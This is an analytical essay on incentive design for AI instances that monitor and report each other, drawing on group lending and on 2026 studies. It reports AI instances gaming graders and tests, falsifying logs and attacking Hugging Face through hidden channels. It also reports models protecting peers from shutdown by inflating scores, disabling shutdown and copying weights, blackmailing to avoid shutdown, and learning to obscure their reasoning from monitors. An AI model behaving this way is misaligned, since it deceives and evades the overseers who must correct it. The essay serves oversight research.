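# Designing incentives for AI instances that monitor and report one another

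## What the scheme is and what it borrows from group lending

In peer reporting among AI instances, a company that runs many copies of an AI model rewards some of them for watching the others and reporting rule-breaking. The company, called the *developer*, sets the rewards and receives the reports. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the instructions, files and earlier output it works from). A *watcher* is an instance that the developer asks to observe another, or rewards for doing so. An *offender* is an instance that has broken a rule the developer gave it. A *report* is a watcher's message to the developer that names an instance and a violation.

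Rewarding reports encourages false ones as well as true ones. A monitoring instance might accuse an innocent instance to collect the reward, or stay silent about a guilty one because it gains more by doing so. Lenders to the poor have faced a similar difficulty since the nineteenth century. Many make borrowers liable for each other's loans, so that neighbours have a reason to watch each other on the lender's behalf. Economists have worked out when this succeeds and when it fails, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI instances that monitor each other.

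### A developer that cannot read the work

A developer might have 1,000 coding instances working on one large program. Each instance has to fix a bug without changing the automated tests, because the developer uses them to check that the fix works. An instance that cannot fix its bug could rewrite the test so that the broken code passes, and the work would look finished to the developer. A second instance, working on a neighbouring file, can see the altered test in the log of changes, and the developer offers it a reward for reporting what it finds.

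The log is too long for the developer to read on its own. AI agents (instances that carry out tasks on their own) write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, according to figures cited in *ParallelPilot* (2026), and a person who concentrates reads 20 to 40. At those rates, 1,000 instances writing without pause would need 5,000 to 7,000 readers. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 programmers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. A watcher also needs a log to look at, but only 41 of 203 said that they logged or audited what their agents did.

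The numbers are larger inside the leading AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is about one in a million of all transcripts. The count of agents comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies publicly measure three things, including the quality of oversight over agents.

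Developers already have instances do some of this monitoring. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one programmer who assigned agents to notice when another agent was stuck, and others who had one agent review a second agent's code and send it back until no faults remained. Stalls and coding errors are the easy case because the instance under review gains nothing from hiding them, while an instance that has broken a rule benefits if the watcher doesn't report it.

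Paying agents for reports is so far mostly a proposal. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studied competing agents that could report each other voluntarily and found few such reports. It suggested small bonuses tied to verified accuracy as future work, but warned that each such addition opens a new line of attack. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) analyzes peer rewards mathematically for cases where one agent's private information is a clue to another's. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that, without payment, whether an agent reports a cheating peer depends far more on which model it runs than on whether it expects an auditor.

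### How group lending works

Poor villagers usually have no collateral, meaning property a bank could seize if they didn't repay a loan, and the bank usually knows little about their character or business. Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, divide the resulting problem into four parts. The bank must find out how risky a borrower is, make sure the borrower uses the loan well, learn whether a borrower who claims to be unable to pay is telling the truth, and compel payment from one who can pay but doesn't want to.

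Economists call the problem of hidden differences in borrowers' riskiness *adverse selection*. Because the lender cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones, it has to charge them all the same price. Suppose a lender must get back 110 on average for every 100 it lends, and that half the applicants repay nine times in ten while the other half repay six times in ten. The lender must then charge everyone about 147, although it could have charged the safe borrowers about 122 if it had been able to identify them. Some safe borrowers will decline the loan at the higher price, and if all of them do, the lender is left with only the risky borrowers and must charge them about 183.

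*Moral hazard* concerns what borrowers do once they have the money. It arises when someone can take a hidden action and leave part of the cost to others. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, models a borrower's choice between a safe and a risky project. In an illustration with invented figures, the safe project returns 160 nine times in ten, the risky one returns 220 six times in ten, and both otherwise return nothing. The safe project is better overall, with an average return of 144 against 132. But a borrower who owes 122, and who pays nothing if the project fails, keeps an average of 34 from the safe project and 59 from the risky one. The borrower therefore chooses the risky project, which reduces the lender's average receipt from 110 to 73.

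Neighbours often know things about a borrower that the bank does not. Ghatak and Guinnane cite fieldwork in Bangladesh by the researcher Helen Todd, who found that many loan applications misstated what the money was for, and that the other members of the borrower's group knew this. *Joint liability* uses that knowledge through a loan contract under which the lender penalises the members of a group if one of them fails to repay. They may have to pay on that member's behalf or, more commonly, they lose access to future loans until someone has repaid the debt. Each member then has a reason to keep risky borrowers out of the group and to object when another member takes reckless risks with the money.

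German credit cooperatives used this arrangement. They began in the 1850s, and about 19,000 of them existed by the First World War. In April 1908 two brothers, both labourers, each borrowed 100 marks at 5% interest from a cooperative in the Prussian Rhineland. Their only security was each other's signature.

The lender in Stiglitz's model has much the same aim as the developer. It would like each borrower to report a neighbour who takes the risky project. A neighbour agrees to pay a fixed sum if the loan goes bad, and in return the borrower gets a larger loan at a lower rate. The drawback is that the neighbour now carries a risk that the bank could bear more easily. The contract works by making the safe project the better joint choice, rather than by getting neighbours to report each other. Stiglitz assumes that two neighbours who each stand behind the other's loan will decide together which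 project to take and, if they choose the risky one, will agree to hide it from the lender.

### The Grameen Bank

The best-known group lender is the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh. The economist Muhammad Yunus began it as a village research project in 1976, and it became a bank in 1983. Under its original rules, as Ghatak and Guinnane describe them, borrowers from one village formed their own groups of five and met every week. Two members received small loans first. If they kept up their weekly instalments, two more members got loans, and so on. If any member defaulted, all five lost access to Grameen credit.

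Stiglitz reported a default rate of about 2% at Grameen, against 60 to 70% at some other lenders, and credited peer monitoring with much of the difference. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because Grameen's staff also supervised borrowers closely and the bank promised repeat loans to those who repaid. Nine years later, Ghatak and Guinnane found no clear evidence of how much of Grameen's success came from joint liability alone.

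Accounts even differ on whether Grameen had joint liability. *Guidelines for Establishing and Operating Grameen-style Microcredit Programs* (Alam and Getubig, 2010) quotes the bank as saying that no member gives a guarantee or has to pay for another. *What is Grameen II?* (Rutherford, 2005) likewise says that villagers borrowed as individuals and undertook to help each other in difficulty. These accounts are compatible with those that describe joint liability if the penalty was the loss of future loans, because one member's default would then stop all five members of a group from borrowing, even though none had guaranteed another's loan.

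Grameen later moved away from this design. In 2000 it began work on Grameen II, which offers a more flexible loan to members who fall behind and so takes pressure off their partners. *Group lending without joint liability* (de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2016) notes that both Grameen and BancoSol, a large Bolivian lender, gave up explicit joint liability but kept the regular group meetings. It is unclear why they did so, though field trials have since compared contracts with and without joint liability. A developer can likewise separate the group from the penalty, by having instances watch each other without punishing them all for one instance's offence.

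### How the two settings correspond

| Group lending | AI instances |
|---|---|
| Lender | Developer |
| Borrower | Instance |
| Default on a loan | Violation of a rule |
| Neighbour in the same group | Watcher |
| Neighbour's knowledge of the borrower | Watcher's access to logs |
| Loss of credit for the whole group | Shared penalty |

Moral hazard and adverse selection both arise with AI instances. Moral hazard arises because an instance that is rewarded when its tests pass has a reason to tamper with them, much as the borrower in Stiglitz's model has a reason to gamble. Adverse selection arises because a developer may not know, before assigning tasks, which models or combinations of model and instructions are prone to cheat.

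A watcher's access to logs resembles a neighbour's knowledge less closely than the table suggests. Villagers learn about each other by living close together, and in Stiglitz's model this knowledge takes no effort to acquire. But the developer decides which logs each watcher may open, and usually has the same logs itself but not enough time to read them. A watcher on a related task already has the relevant files in its context, so it can easily notice what an outside reader would have to search for.

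Other differences could make the analogy fail altogether. A lender knows a borrower has defaulted when an instalment doesn't arrive on the day it is due, so it knows when to apply the group's penalty, even if it can't tell bad luck from bad faith. A rewritten test, however, may never be discovered. The group is penalized only if someone discovers the violation, and every member can make that less likely by saying nothing.

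Grameen's rules bar close relatives from the same group, according to Alam and Getubig, yet two instances of one model resemble each other more than any relatives do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can easily duplicate AI systems, and lists collusion and correlated failure among similar systems as risks. If copies share an aim that the developer did not intend, a watcher may prefer to shield the offender. Even an honest watcher may share the offender's blind spot, misread the rule as the offender did, and find nothing to report.

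Group lending depends on poor families valuing their next loan, but an AI instance may not value the reward a developer offers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents do not care about money or personal freedom by default, so fines and imprisonment may not deter them. Making agents care about these things could backfire, because an agent that valued its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the people it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

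### The quantities in the example

Suppose the developer uses points to score the example of the altered test. The offender gains 15 points by tampering, because it gets credit for a task it would otherwise have failed. If the developer establishes the violation, the offender loses 50. A watcher that reports the tampering gains 40 points once the developer confirms the report, and loses 20 if the developer refutes it. A watcher that stays silent loses 50 if the developer later discovers the violation some other way. This penalty is fair only if the developer can show that the watcher had seen the evidence.

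| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Watcher's reward for a confirmed report | 40 |
| F | Watcher's penalty for a refuted report | 20 |
| M | Watcher's penalty for a silence later discovered | 50 |
| P | Offender's penalty | 50 |
| G | Offender's gain from the violation | 15 |
| S | Shared penalty, for each member of the group | 20 |
| d | Probability that the developer discovers a violation nobody reports | 0.1 |
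| k | Fraction of a side payment's value that reaches the instance being paid | 0.5 |

The shared penalty S applies only if the developer adopts joint liability. Every member of the group then loses 20 points when one member commits a violation. The probability d is the chance that the developer detects an unreported violation by its own means, such as spot checks or a failure that surfaces weeks later. When d is 0.1, nine in ten violations that no watcher reports stay hidden.

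An offender might also try to bribe a watcher to stay silent, and k is the fraction of what the offender gives up that reaches the watcher as a benefit. Instances generally cannot give each other points, but they can do each other favours, such as taking over a tedious piece of work. A favour may be worth less to the receiver than the effort the giver puts in. With k at 0.5, an offender that gives up 10 points' worth of effort delivers a benefit worth 5.

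The values are illustrative. Multiplying all six point amounts by the same positive number would not change the choices of an instance that cares only about its average score, so its choices depend on the two fractions d and k and on the relative sizes of the point amounts.

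## How often AI instances report each other without a reward

A developer would not need to reward reports if enough instances reported violations anyway. In the example of the altered test, where the gain is 15 points and the penalty is 50, tampering no longer benefits the offender on average once the chance of discovery reaches 30%. Suppose watchers report a fraction r of violations, and the developer confirms every report and discovers a tenth of the rest itself. The chance of discovery is then r + 0.1 × (1 − r), which reaches 30% when r is about 22%. With no reports, tampering gains the offender an average of 10 points.

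Evidence from 2026 puts the unpaid rate anywhere between zero and well over half of the instances that notice a violation.

### DeepMind's mathematics swarm

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics (*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, 2026). According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, they gave 100 agents 71 problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library of every proof that had passed an automatic grader. In the instructions, the researchers warned the agents that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit.

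All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, but according to the technology site tbreak, each had a randomly chosen mathematical persona. The agents competed as well as collaborated, because each problem closed permanently once one agent's proof passed.

In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found that the grader checked the text of a theorem but not what its symbols meant. An agent could redefine the symbols to turn an open conjecture into a trivial statement. The fake proofs passed the grader and went into the library, where other agents found them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted fake proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

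Of the 100 agents in the swarm, 62 never noticed the cheating. Of the 38 that noticed, 9 dismissed the rules outright and cheated, 5 cheated after first refusing, and 24 resisted, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. So 63% of the agents that knew about the cheating opposed it, although nobody had asked them to watch each other.

One of the 24 audited the library and told three other agents that cheats had swindled them. It filed complaints demanding disqualifications and stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored order. Another reproduced the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. A third demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Some only broadcast instructions not to cheat, so probably fewer than 24 agents sent the organisers a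 report naming an offender.

None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback address that the researchers read only after the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Paglieri and colleagues, whom tbreak quotes, call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". In the terms of the example, r was zero however many agents complained, because the developer confirmed nothing, so a reward for confirmed reports would have changed little.

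The lack of any response also led to more cheating. One agent feared the warning at first, but after seeing fake proofs go unpunished, it concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". An offender in the example would reason the same way, leaving the test alone while it is certain it would be discovered and tampering once it puts the chance of discovery below 30%. Other agents gave up honest work after repeatedly losing problems to cheats that had put in a fraction of the effort.

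Clark adds that some of the agents that started cheating also described the flaw to the organisers and suggested fixes. A developer that rewarded every useful disclosure would therefore have rewarded some of the agents that cheated.

The split between cheats and whistleblowers recurred in independent runs, but 63% may be more than a developer could expect elsewhere. The whistleblowers had something to gain, because each fake proof took a problem away from them and a successful complaint might have brought it back. They also ran little risk of accusing the innocent, since every proof that the grader accepted after the discovery was fake. At least one of them guessed that the organisers had planted the problems as a test of honesty, which may have influenced its behaviour.

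### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reconstructs what followed from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

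OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

These agents had far more in common than the mathematicians did. An estimated 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks wanted a way to fool the automatic scorer. A method that worked for one would work for the rest. Most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR's automated analysis found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents.

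Many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the attack malicious and did not take part. But METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, and found only between three and six. None of them sent an alert.

The agents' reasoning suggests why. One agent noticed exposed credentials, considered reporting them and decided that this was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some treated the message board as the proper authority. One of these found a private key in the logs and asked the other agents to contain the problem.

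Agents on the board did occasionally restrain each other. One agent wanted to email a real researcher for access to a dataset and first asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. So at least some of these agents could recognise a violation and object to it, but they did so among themselves, without telling OpenAI.

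Having many agents may not be enough to ensure that one of them reports misbehaviour. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a one-in-400 chance of alerting a human, the chance of at least one alert would have been about 95%. None did, which suggests that each agent's chance was even lower or that their decisions were not independent. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour may be dangerously correlated across instances, and most of these agents were copies of one model reading the same messages.

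OpenAI had already had one warning by other means, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4 and led to a security investigation. The company moved to a new system, erasing the messages earlier agents had left, and let experiments restart on July 7. Agents were communicating again by the next day.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. Several of the board's projects needed a volunteer to try something that could ruin its own attempt, with nothing to gain from the result. One coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which found agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

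Recruiters sometimes pressed volunteers hard. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already worthless and that the information would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent agreed, writing that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, though METR did not establish that it followed through. A different volunteer announced a risky experiment and never posted again. Within ten minutes, the others were warning each other not to repeat the experiment.

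The agents' calculations fit the example's assumption, that an instance cares only about its own average score, better than their conduct suggests. Such an instance would not sacrifice itself for strangers, so their conduct seems to count against any scheme based on points. But recruiters approached agents with little to lose. Although one volunteer still had a large budget, it believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway and put the value of its own prospects near zero. By contrast, an agent that expected to pass withdrew from its own experiment because it put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20%, against a benefit of less than 5%.

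Impossible tasks leave many instances believing they have already failed. Such an instance has little to fear from losing points, so the offender's penalty of 50 points and the watcher's penalty for silence may have no effect on it.

OpenAI's training may also have contributed. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and an agent might have taken a request on the board for a legitimate instruction. METR did not investigate this.

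### Instances asked to read the transcripts

The agents on the board had no duty to watch each other. But METR's investigators asked AI agents to look for misconduct in the transcripts, which were too long for people to read. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the reader's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second reader review the behaviour, it replied that the first might have overstated its seriousness, since the other agents on the board had approved. METR saw no sign that either reader was lying, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie.

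In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions, so a monitor that relied on those logs would have read some false entries. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

These weaknesses also affect the figure of three to six. AI readers did that search too, and a similar search for falsified logs missed some known cases, so a few more agents may have thought about alerting someone. The search is less likely to have missed a successful alert, because OpenAI would have received it.

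### Models that grade a peer

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, act as watchers when an honest report would lead to another model's shutdown. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with a peer, but never told it to protect that peer. All eight protected the peer at least some of the time. Their methods included making deliberate errors in their answers and interfering with the shutdown process.

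*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues there and at UC Santa Cruz. The researchers invented a company in which one model, the critic, had to review the performance of another model, its peer, or manage the files containing the peer's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. In the review task, the peer would be shut down if it scored below a set threshold. Critics marked wrong answers as correct to lift the peer above the threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical justifications for doing so.

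The highest rates of peer protection came from sabotage rather than grading. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Protection was weaker but still present when the critic had a bad history with the peer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. This is a much smaller problem for a developer than an inflated review, which looks like an honest one. A developer that receives a refusal knows it has no report and can ask another watcher.

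Some critics graded accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and raised the scores when they believed no one was. A developer that tested its critics only in trials where they believed they were being monitored would overestimate their honesty.

The most obvious objection is that the scenarios were artificial. In March 2026 Google DeepMind reported that models schemed to prevent their own shutdown mainly when the prompt stressed the importance of completing a goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without such language, which companies' real prompts hardly ever contain. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts had not contained such language either. The team also ran the file-copying scenarios in two tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too.

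The general finding is more reliable than the exact percentages. When other researchers reran the tests on five of the models, they found the same tendency, and it was again stronger when the model and its peer had a good shared history. But their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime. They also ran a test that replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

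That last result affects which remedy a developer should choose. If the models were loyal to other AIs in particular, a developer might have to avoid using AI watchers for serious offences. A general reluctance to cause harm would be easier to address, because the developer controls how much harm a report does. In the example, the offender loses 50 points, a far milder penalty than deletion, and a watcher might report more honestly when the penalty is milder. The tests can't confirm this, because honest criticism always meant that the peer would be shut down. Song said her team didn't know why the models behaved this way.

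### Why the cases differ

| | Mathematics swarm | Hugging Face attack | Shutdown tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the peer's misconduct on the watcher | Lost problems to cheats | Hoped to share the benefit | None: the peer had only performed badly |
| Route to the developer | A feedback address that nobody monitored | No obvious route | The review itself |
| Who could see the conduct | Other agents, and organisers if they looked | Other agents on the board | The critic |
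| Consequence of a report | Possible loss of credit for the cheat | Unknown to the agents | Shutdown of the peer |
| Outcome | 24 of the 38 agents that noticed resisted | No alerts from about 1,200 agents | All eight models sometimes protected the peer |

Different interests are the most natural explanation for the contrast between the mathematicians and the hackers. The honest mathematicians lost their problems to cheaters, while the agents on the board stood to gain from any cheat that worked. The borrowers in Stiglitz's model keep quiet for much the same reason. But the rivalry that gave 24 agents a grievance also pushed 5 others into cheating, so a developer that set instances against each other would encourage some of the misconduct it wanted reported. Rivals also have a motive to accuse each other falsely.

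Openness may also have helped. tbreak reports that Paglieri and colleagues contrast their shared library and message board with cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few objected. But the Hugging Face agents could see each other's misconduct, and their board was hidden only from OpenAI. If openness made the difference, it was probably because the mathematicians thought the organisers could see the same evidence and would act on a complaint.

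A developer might respond to the Hugging Face case by cutting off communication between instances. The Next Web points out that this would also prevent instances from noticing each other's violations. Instances may also find ways to communicate anyway. Clark reports that in June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although their task allowed them only to read the internet. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

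The Hugging Face agents had no obvious place to send complaints, which is the easiest thing for a developer to add. That can't fully explain why they didn't report, since they never looked for a way to do so even though they searched tirelessly for ways to cheat. Providing a channel doesn't guarantee reports either. The competing agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, whose situation was close to the mathematicians', had one and seldom used it.

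None of these studies compared agents that earned a reward for reporting with similar agents that did not, so they can't show whether 40 points would have persuaded one of the Hugging Face agents to alert OpenAI, or whether a reward would have changed how the mathematical whistleblowers behaved. They also provide almost no evidence about false accusations, because the swarm and the attack both involved real and widespread misconduct, and the critics' errors favoured the peer.

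The remaining possible explanation is the choice of model, which *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* found mattered more than the expectation of an audit. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied all 24 whistleblowers in the mathematics swarm, also frequently copied a peer's weights in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz tests. To find out whether its own instances would reach the 22% in the example, a developer has to measure them on its own tasks and have someone read the reports.

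## What to pay for a report and in what form

A reward produces reports only if it changes what a watcher does. The developer can give the example's points as a training reward, a score the instance sees while it works, continued operation or wider access, or a promise of money or computing time. Training clearly changes what models do. The evidence that the other forms change behavior is much weaker, and some of it suggests they have no effect.

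### Reward during training

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The instance that files a report receives nothing, but its score changes the model used for later instances. Training therefore reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, even if the reporting instance doesn't want a high score.

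Training can also make agents stop reporting. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed agents through training on collective rewards and tested whether they would alert humans in three scenarios. Reporting was near zero from step 100 to step 200 of training in the takeover scenario, and from step 150 to step 200 in the cyberattack scenario. In the whistleblowing scenario, it fell and then returned to its step 50 level by step 190. Reporting fell even though the agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong. One hypothesis is that training never rewarded them for anything outside their own setting. *Avalon-M1* suggests research on rewarding reports during training but does not test this.

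The best evidence that training can make reports more honest comes from models reporting on themselves. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model at OpenAI to follow each answer with a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and a weaker model, which counted badly, judged the result. The model learned to fool this judge by stating the required word count after each sentence. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failed answers, but the confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%, even though the same weak model judged them.

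### A score shown during the task

Writing the reward of 40 and the penalty of 20 into the watcher's instructions would be easier than changing the model, but numbers that appear only in the instructions have had much less effect. The Hugging Face attack suggests that instructions alone could work, since most of the agents attacked to learn how the scorer worked, and Anderson treats the case as an example of strong reward-seeking. But those agents were probably pursuing the kind of score that their training had taught them to pursue.

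In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose a stated number of points for a wrong one, and score zero for declining to answer. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, kept answering almost every question, even on a very hard exam where they were often wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

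The wording of a choice can affect a model's behavior more than the stakes do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed telling models how confident they must be before answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such a rule on small open models. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. A developer that introduces a reporting form and a reward together could therefore mistake the form's effect for the reward's. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by never answering.

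The size of the rewards and penalties can also matter, although multiplying them all by the same number should change nothing. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this with five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Changing only the scale of the payoffs altered how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. A watcher might therefore behave differently with a reward of 4 and a penalty of 2 than with 40 and 20.

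Penalties that instances impose on each other have done no better. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), groups of four model instances played ten rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every player, so the group gained from contributions but each player gained by holding back. In one version, players could then spend a token to take three from another player. This option raises final-round contributions among people by about 12 tokens, but it lowered them among the models by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. At three of the six sizes, players that had contributed more tended to be punished more.

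Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models, which are now old and weak, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. The software that read their replies sometimes counted an unclear punishment as no punishment. Stronger models might respond as people do, but a developer can't assume that instances will behave better just because their peers can fine them.

### Continued operation, money and computing time

Models respond to threats of shutdown, but often in ways a developer would not want. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes earlier test scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

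Threatening a model can also teach it to conceal. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) repeated an experiment in which synthetic documents taught the model GPT-OSS-120B to hide product defects from customers. Further documents then described a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected any plan to conceal. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, yet the model learned to make its strategy harder to read. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. A watcher whose survival depended on its reports would have a similar reason to hide its mistakes. None of these experiments tested wider access as a reward for honest reports.

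Promises of money are less dangerous but seem to do little. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as counting zeros in a table. Offering pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an offer of money raised one model's stated motivation from 81 to 85 but slightly lowered its performance.

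Rewarding a model with an outcome it prefers, instead of money, may not improve its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes for each model. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. The prospect of funding a highly ranked outcome did not reliably improve a model's work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the models to perform well improved their work in 25 of the 28.

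A report's consequences may affect a monitor more than any reward for making it. The models did worse work when success would fund a harmful cause than when there was no cause. This fits the Berkeley and Santa Cruz tests, in which critics raised the scores of peers that faced shutdown.

These experiments measured the quality of work rather than willingness to report, and a promise might influence a simple choice such as whether to report even if it can't improve an essay. A small tournament in May 2025 tested something closer to the developer's problem. Two researchers offered models shares of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment (aims or conduct their developers did not intend). Most models said they had none. Two Gemini models shared the prize for minor admissions, such as a tendency to make things up. One asked for computing time to test itself for bias, and the other mostly asked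 for donations to safety research. The organisers carried out both requests.

The payment probably did not produce these disclosures, because the organisers appeared to get similar answers in testing when they told the models that no reward would follow. One of the winners warned that such a bounty encourages models to overstate the importance of their faults. A watcher describing someone else's faults would have the same incentive.

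Clear instructions and a place to send reports seem like a better first step than promising a prize. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave coding agents a tool for reporting broken tests and a policy against reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The agents then cheated less and detected more of the defects. A developer can add training rewards if these measures don't produce enough reports.

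### Whether training on reports teaches concealment

Anderson objects that adding another AI grader to look for misconduct will not solve the problem. As long as misconduct earns a high reward, training will favour subtler misconduct, or agents that collude to hide it from the grader. The agents might even learn to communicate through messages hidden in ordinary text. Anderson adds that this could happen even if the developer never directly pushes agents to evade monitors.

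In the example, an instance that openly rewrites a test gains 15 points but loses 50 when it is reported, so it ends 35 points down. An instance that hides the same change in an obscure file keeps its 15 points. If both results feed into training, later instances will be more likely to hide the change.

Barak and colleagues avoid this pressure by letting a model that cheated keep its original reward and get another for confessing. They argue that an honest confession is then the easiest way to get that second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so cheating has the higher expected reward. The judge might also accept a false confession half the time, but it can easily check a confession that shows exactly how the model cheated. If it accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected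 reward than confessing falsely.

This reply works less well for reports about others, because the offender doesn't collect the reward for honesty. Under the example's rules, the offender loses 50 points when a watcher reports it, so it still benefits from hiding. The developer could instead cancel only the 15 points the offender gained. That would reduce the value of concealment from 50 points to 15, but it would no longer deter tampering, because an offender would never end up worse off than if it had left the test alone.

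*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* suggests reducing this conflict by having models report tasks that have a loophole. Checking such a report should be easier than finding the loophole, and a second model could test the report by trying to exploit the loophole. In the example, a watcher could report that instances can edit the tests, and the developer could block such edits without penalising anyone. That would prevent later violations but would not reveal which instances had already cheated.

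Developers may also be able to undo concealment with further training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, another 700 steps of training made the model that hid product defects disclose more of them and made its remaining deceptions easier to detect. One version of the training eliminated the deception on that test. Such training is a less complete solution for a developer that doesn't yet know what its instances are hiding. Confessions have a similar weakness, since Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer their questions honestly but reveal nothing they didn't think to ask about.

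The objection therefore applies more strongly to penalising offenders in training than to rewarding watchers. Leaving reports out of training isn't safe either, as the decline in *Avalon-M1* shows.

### How sure a watcher must be

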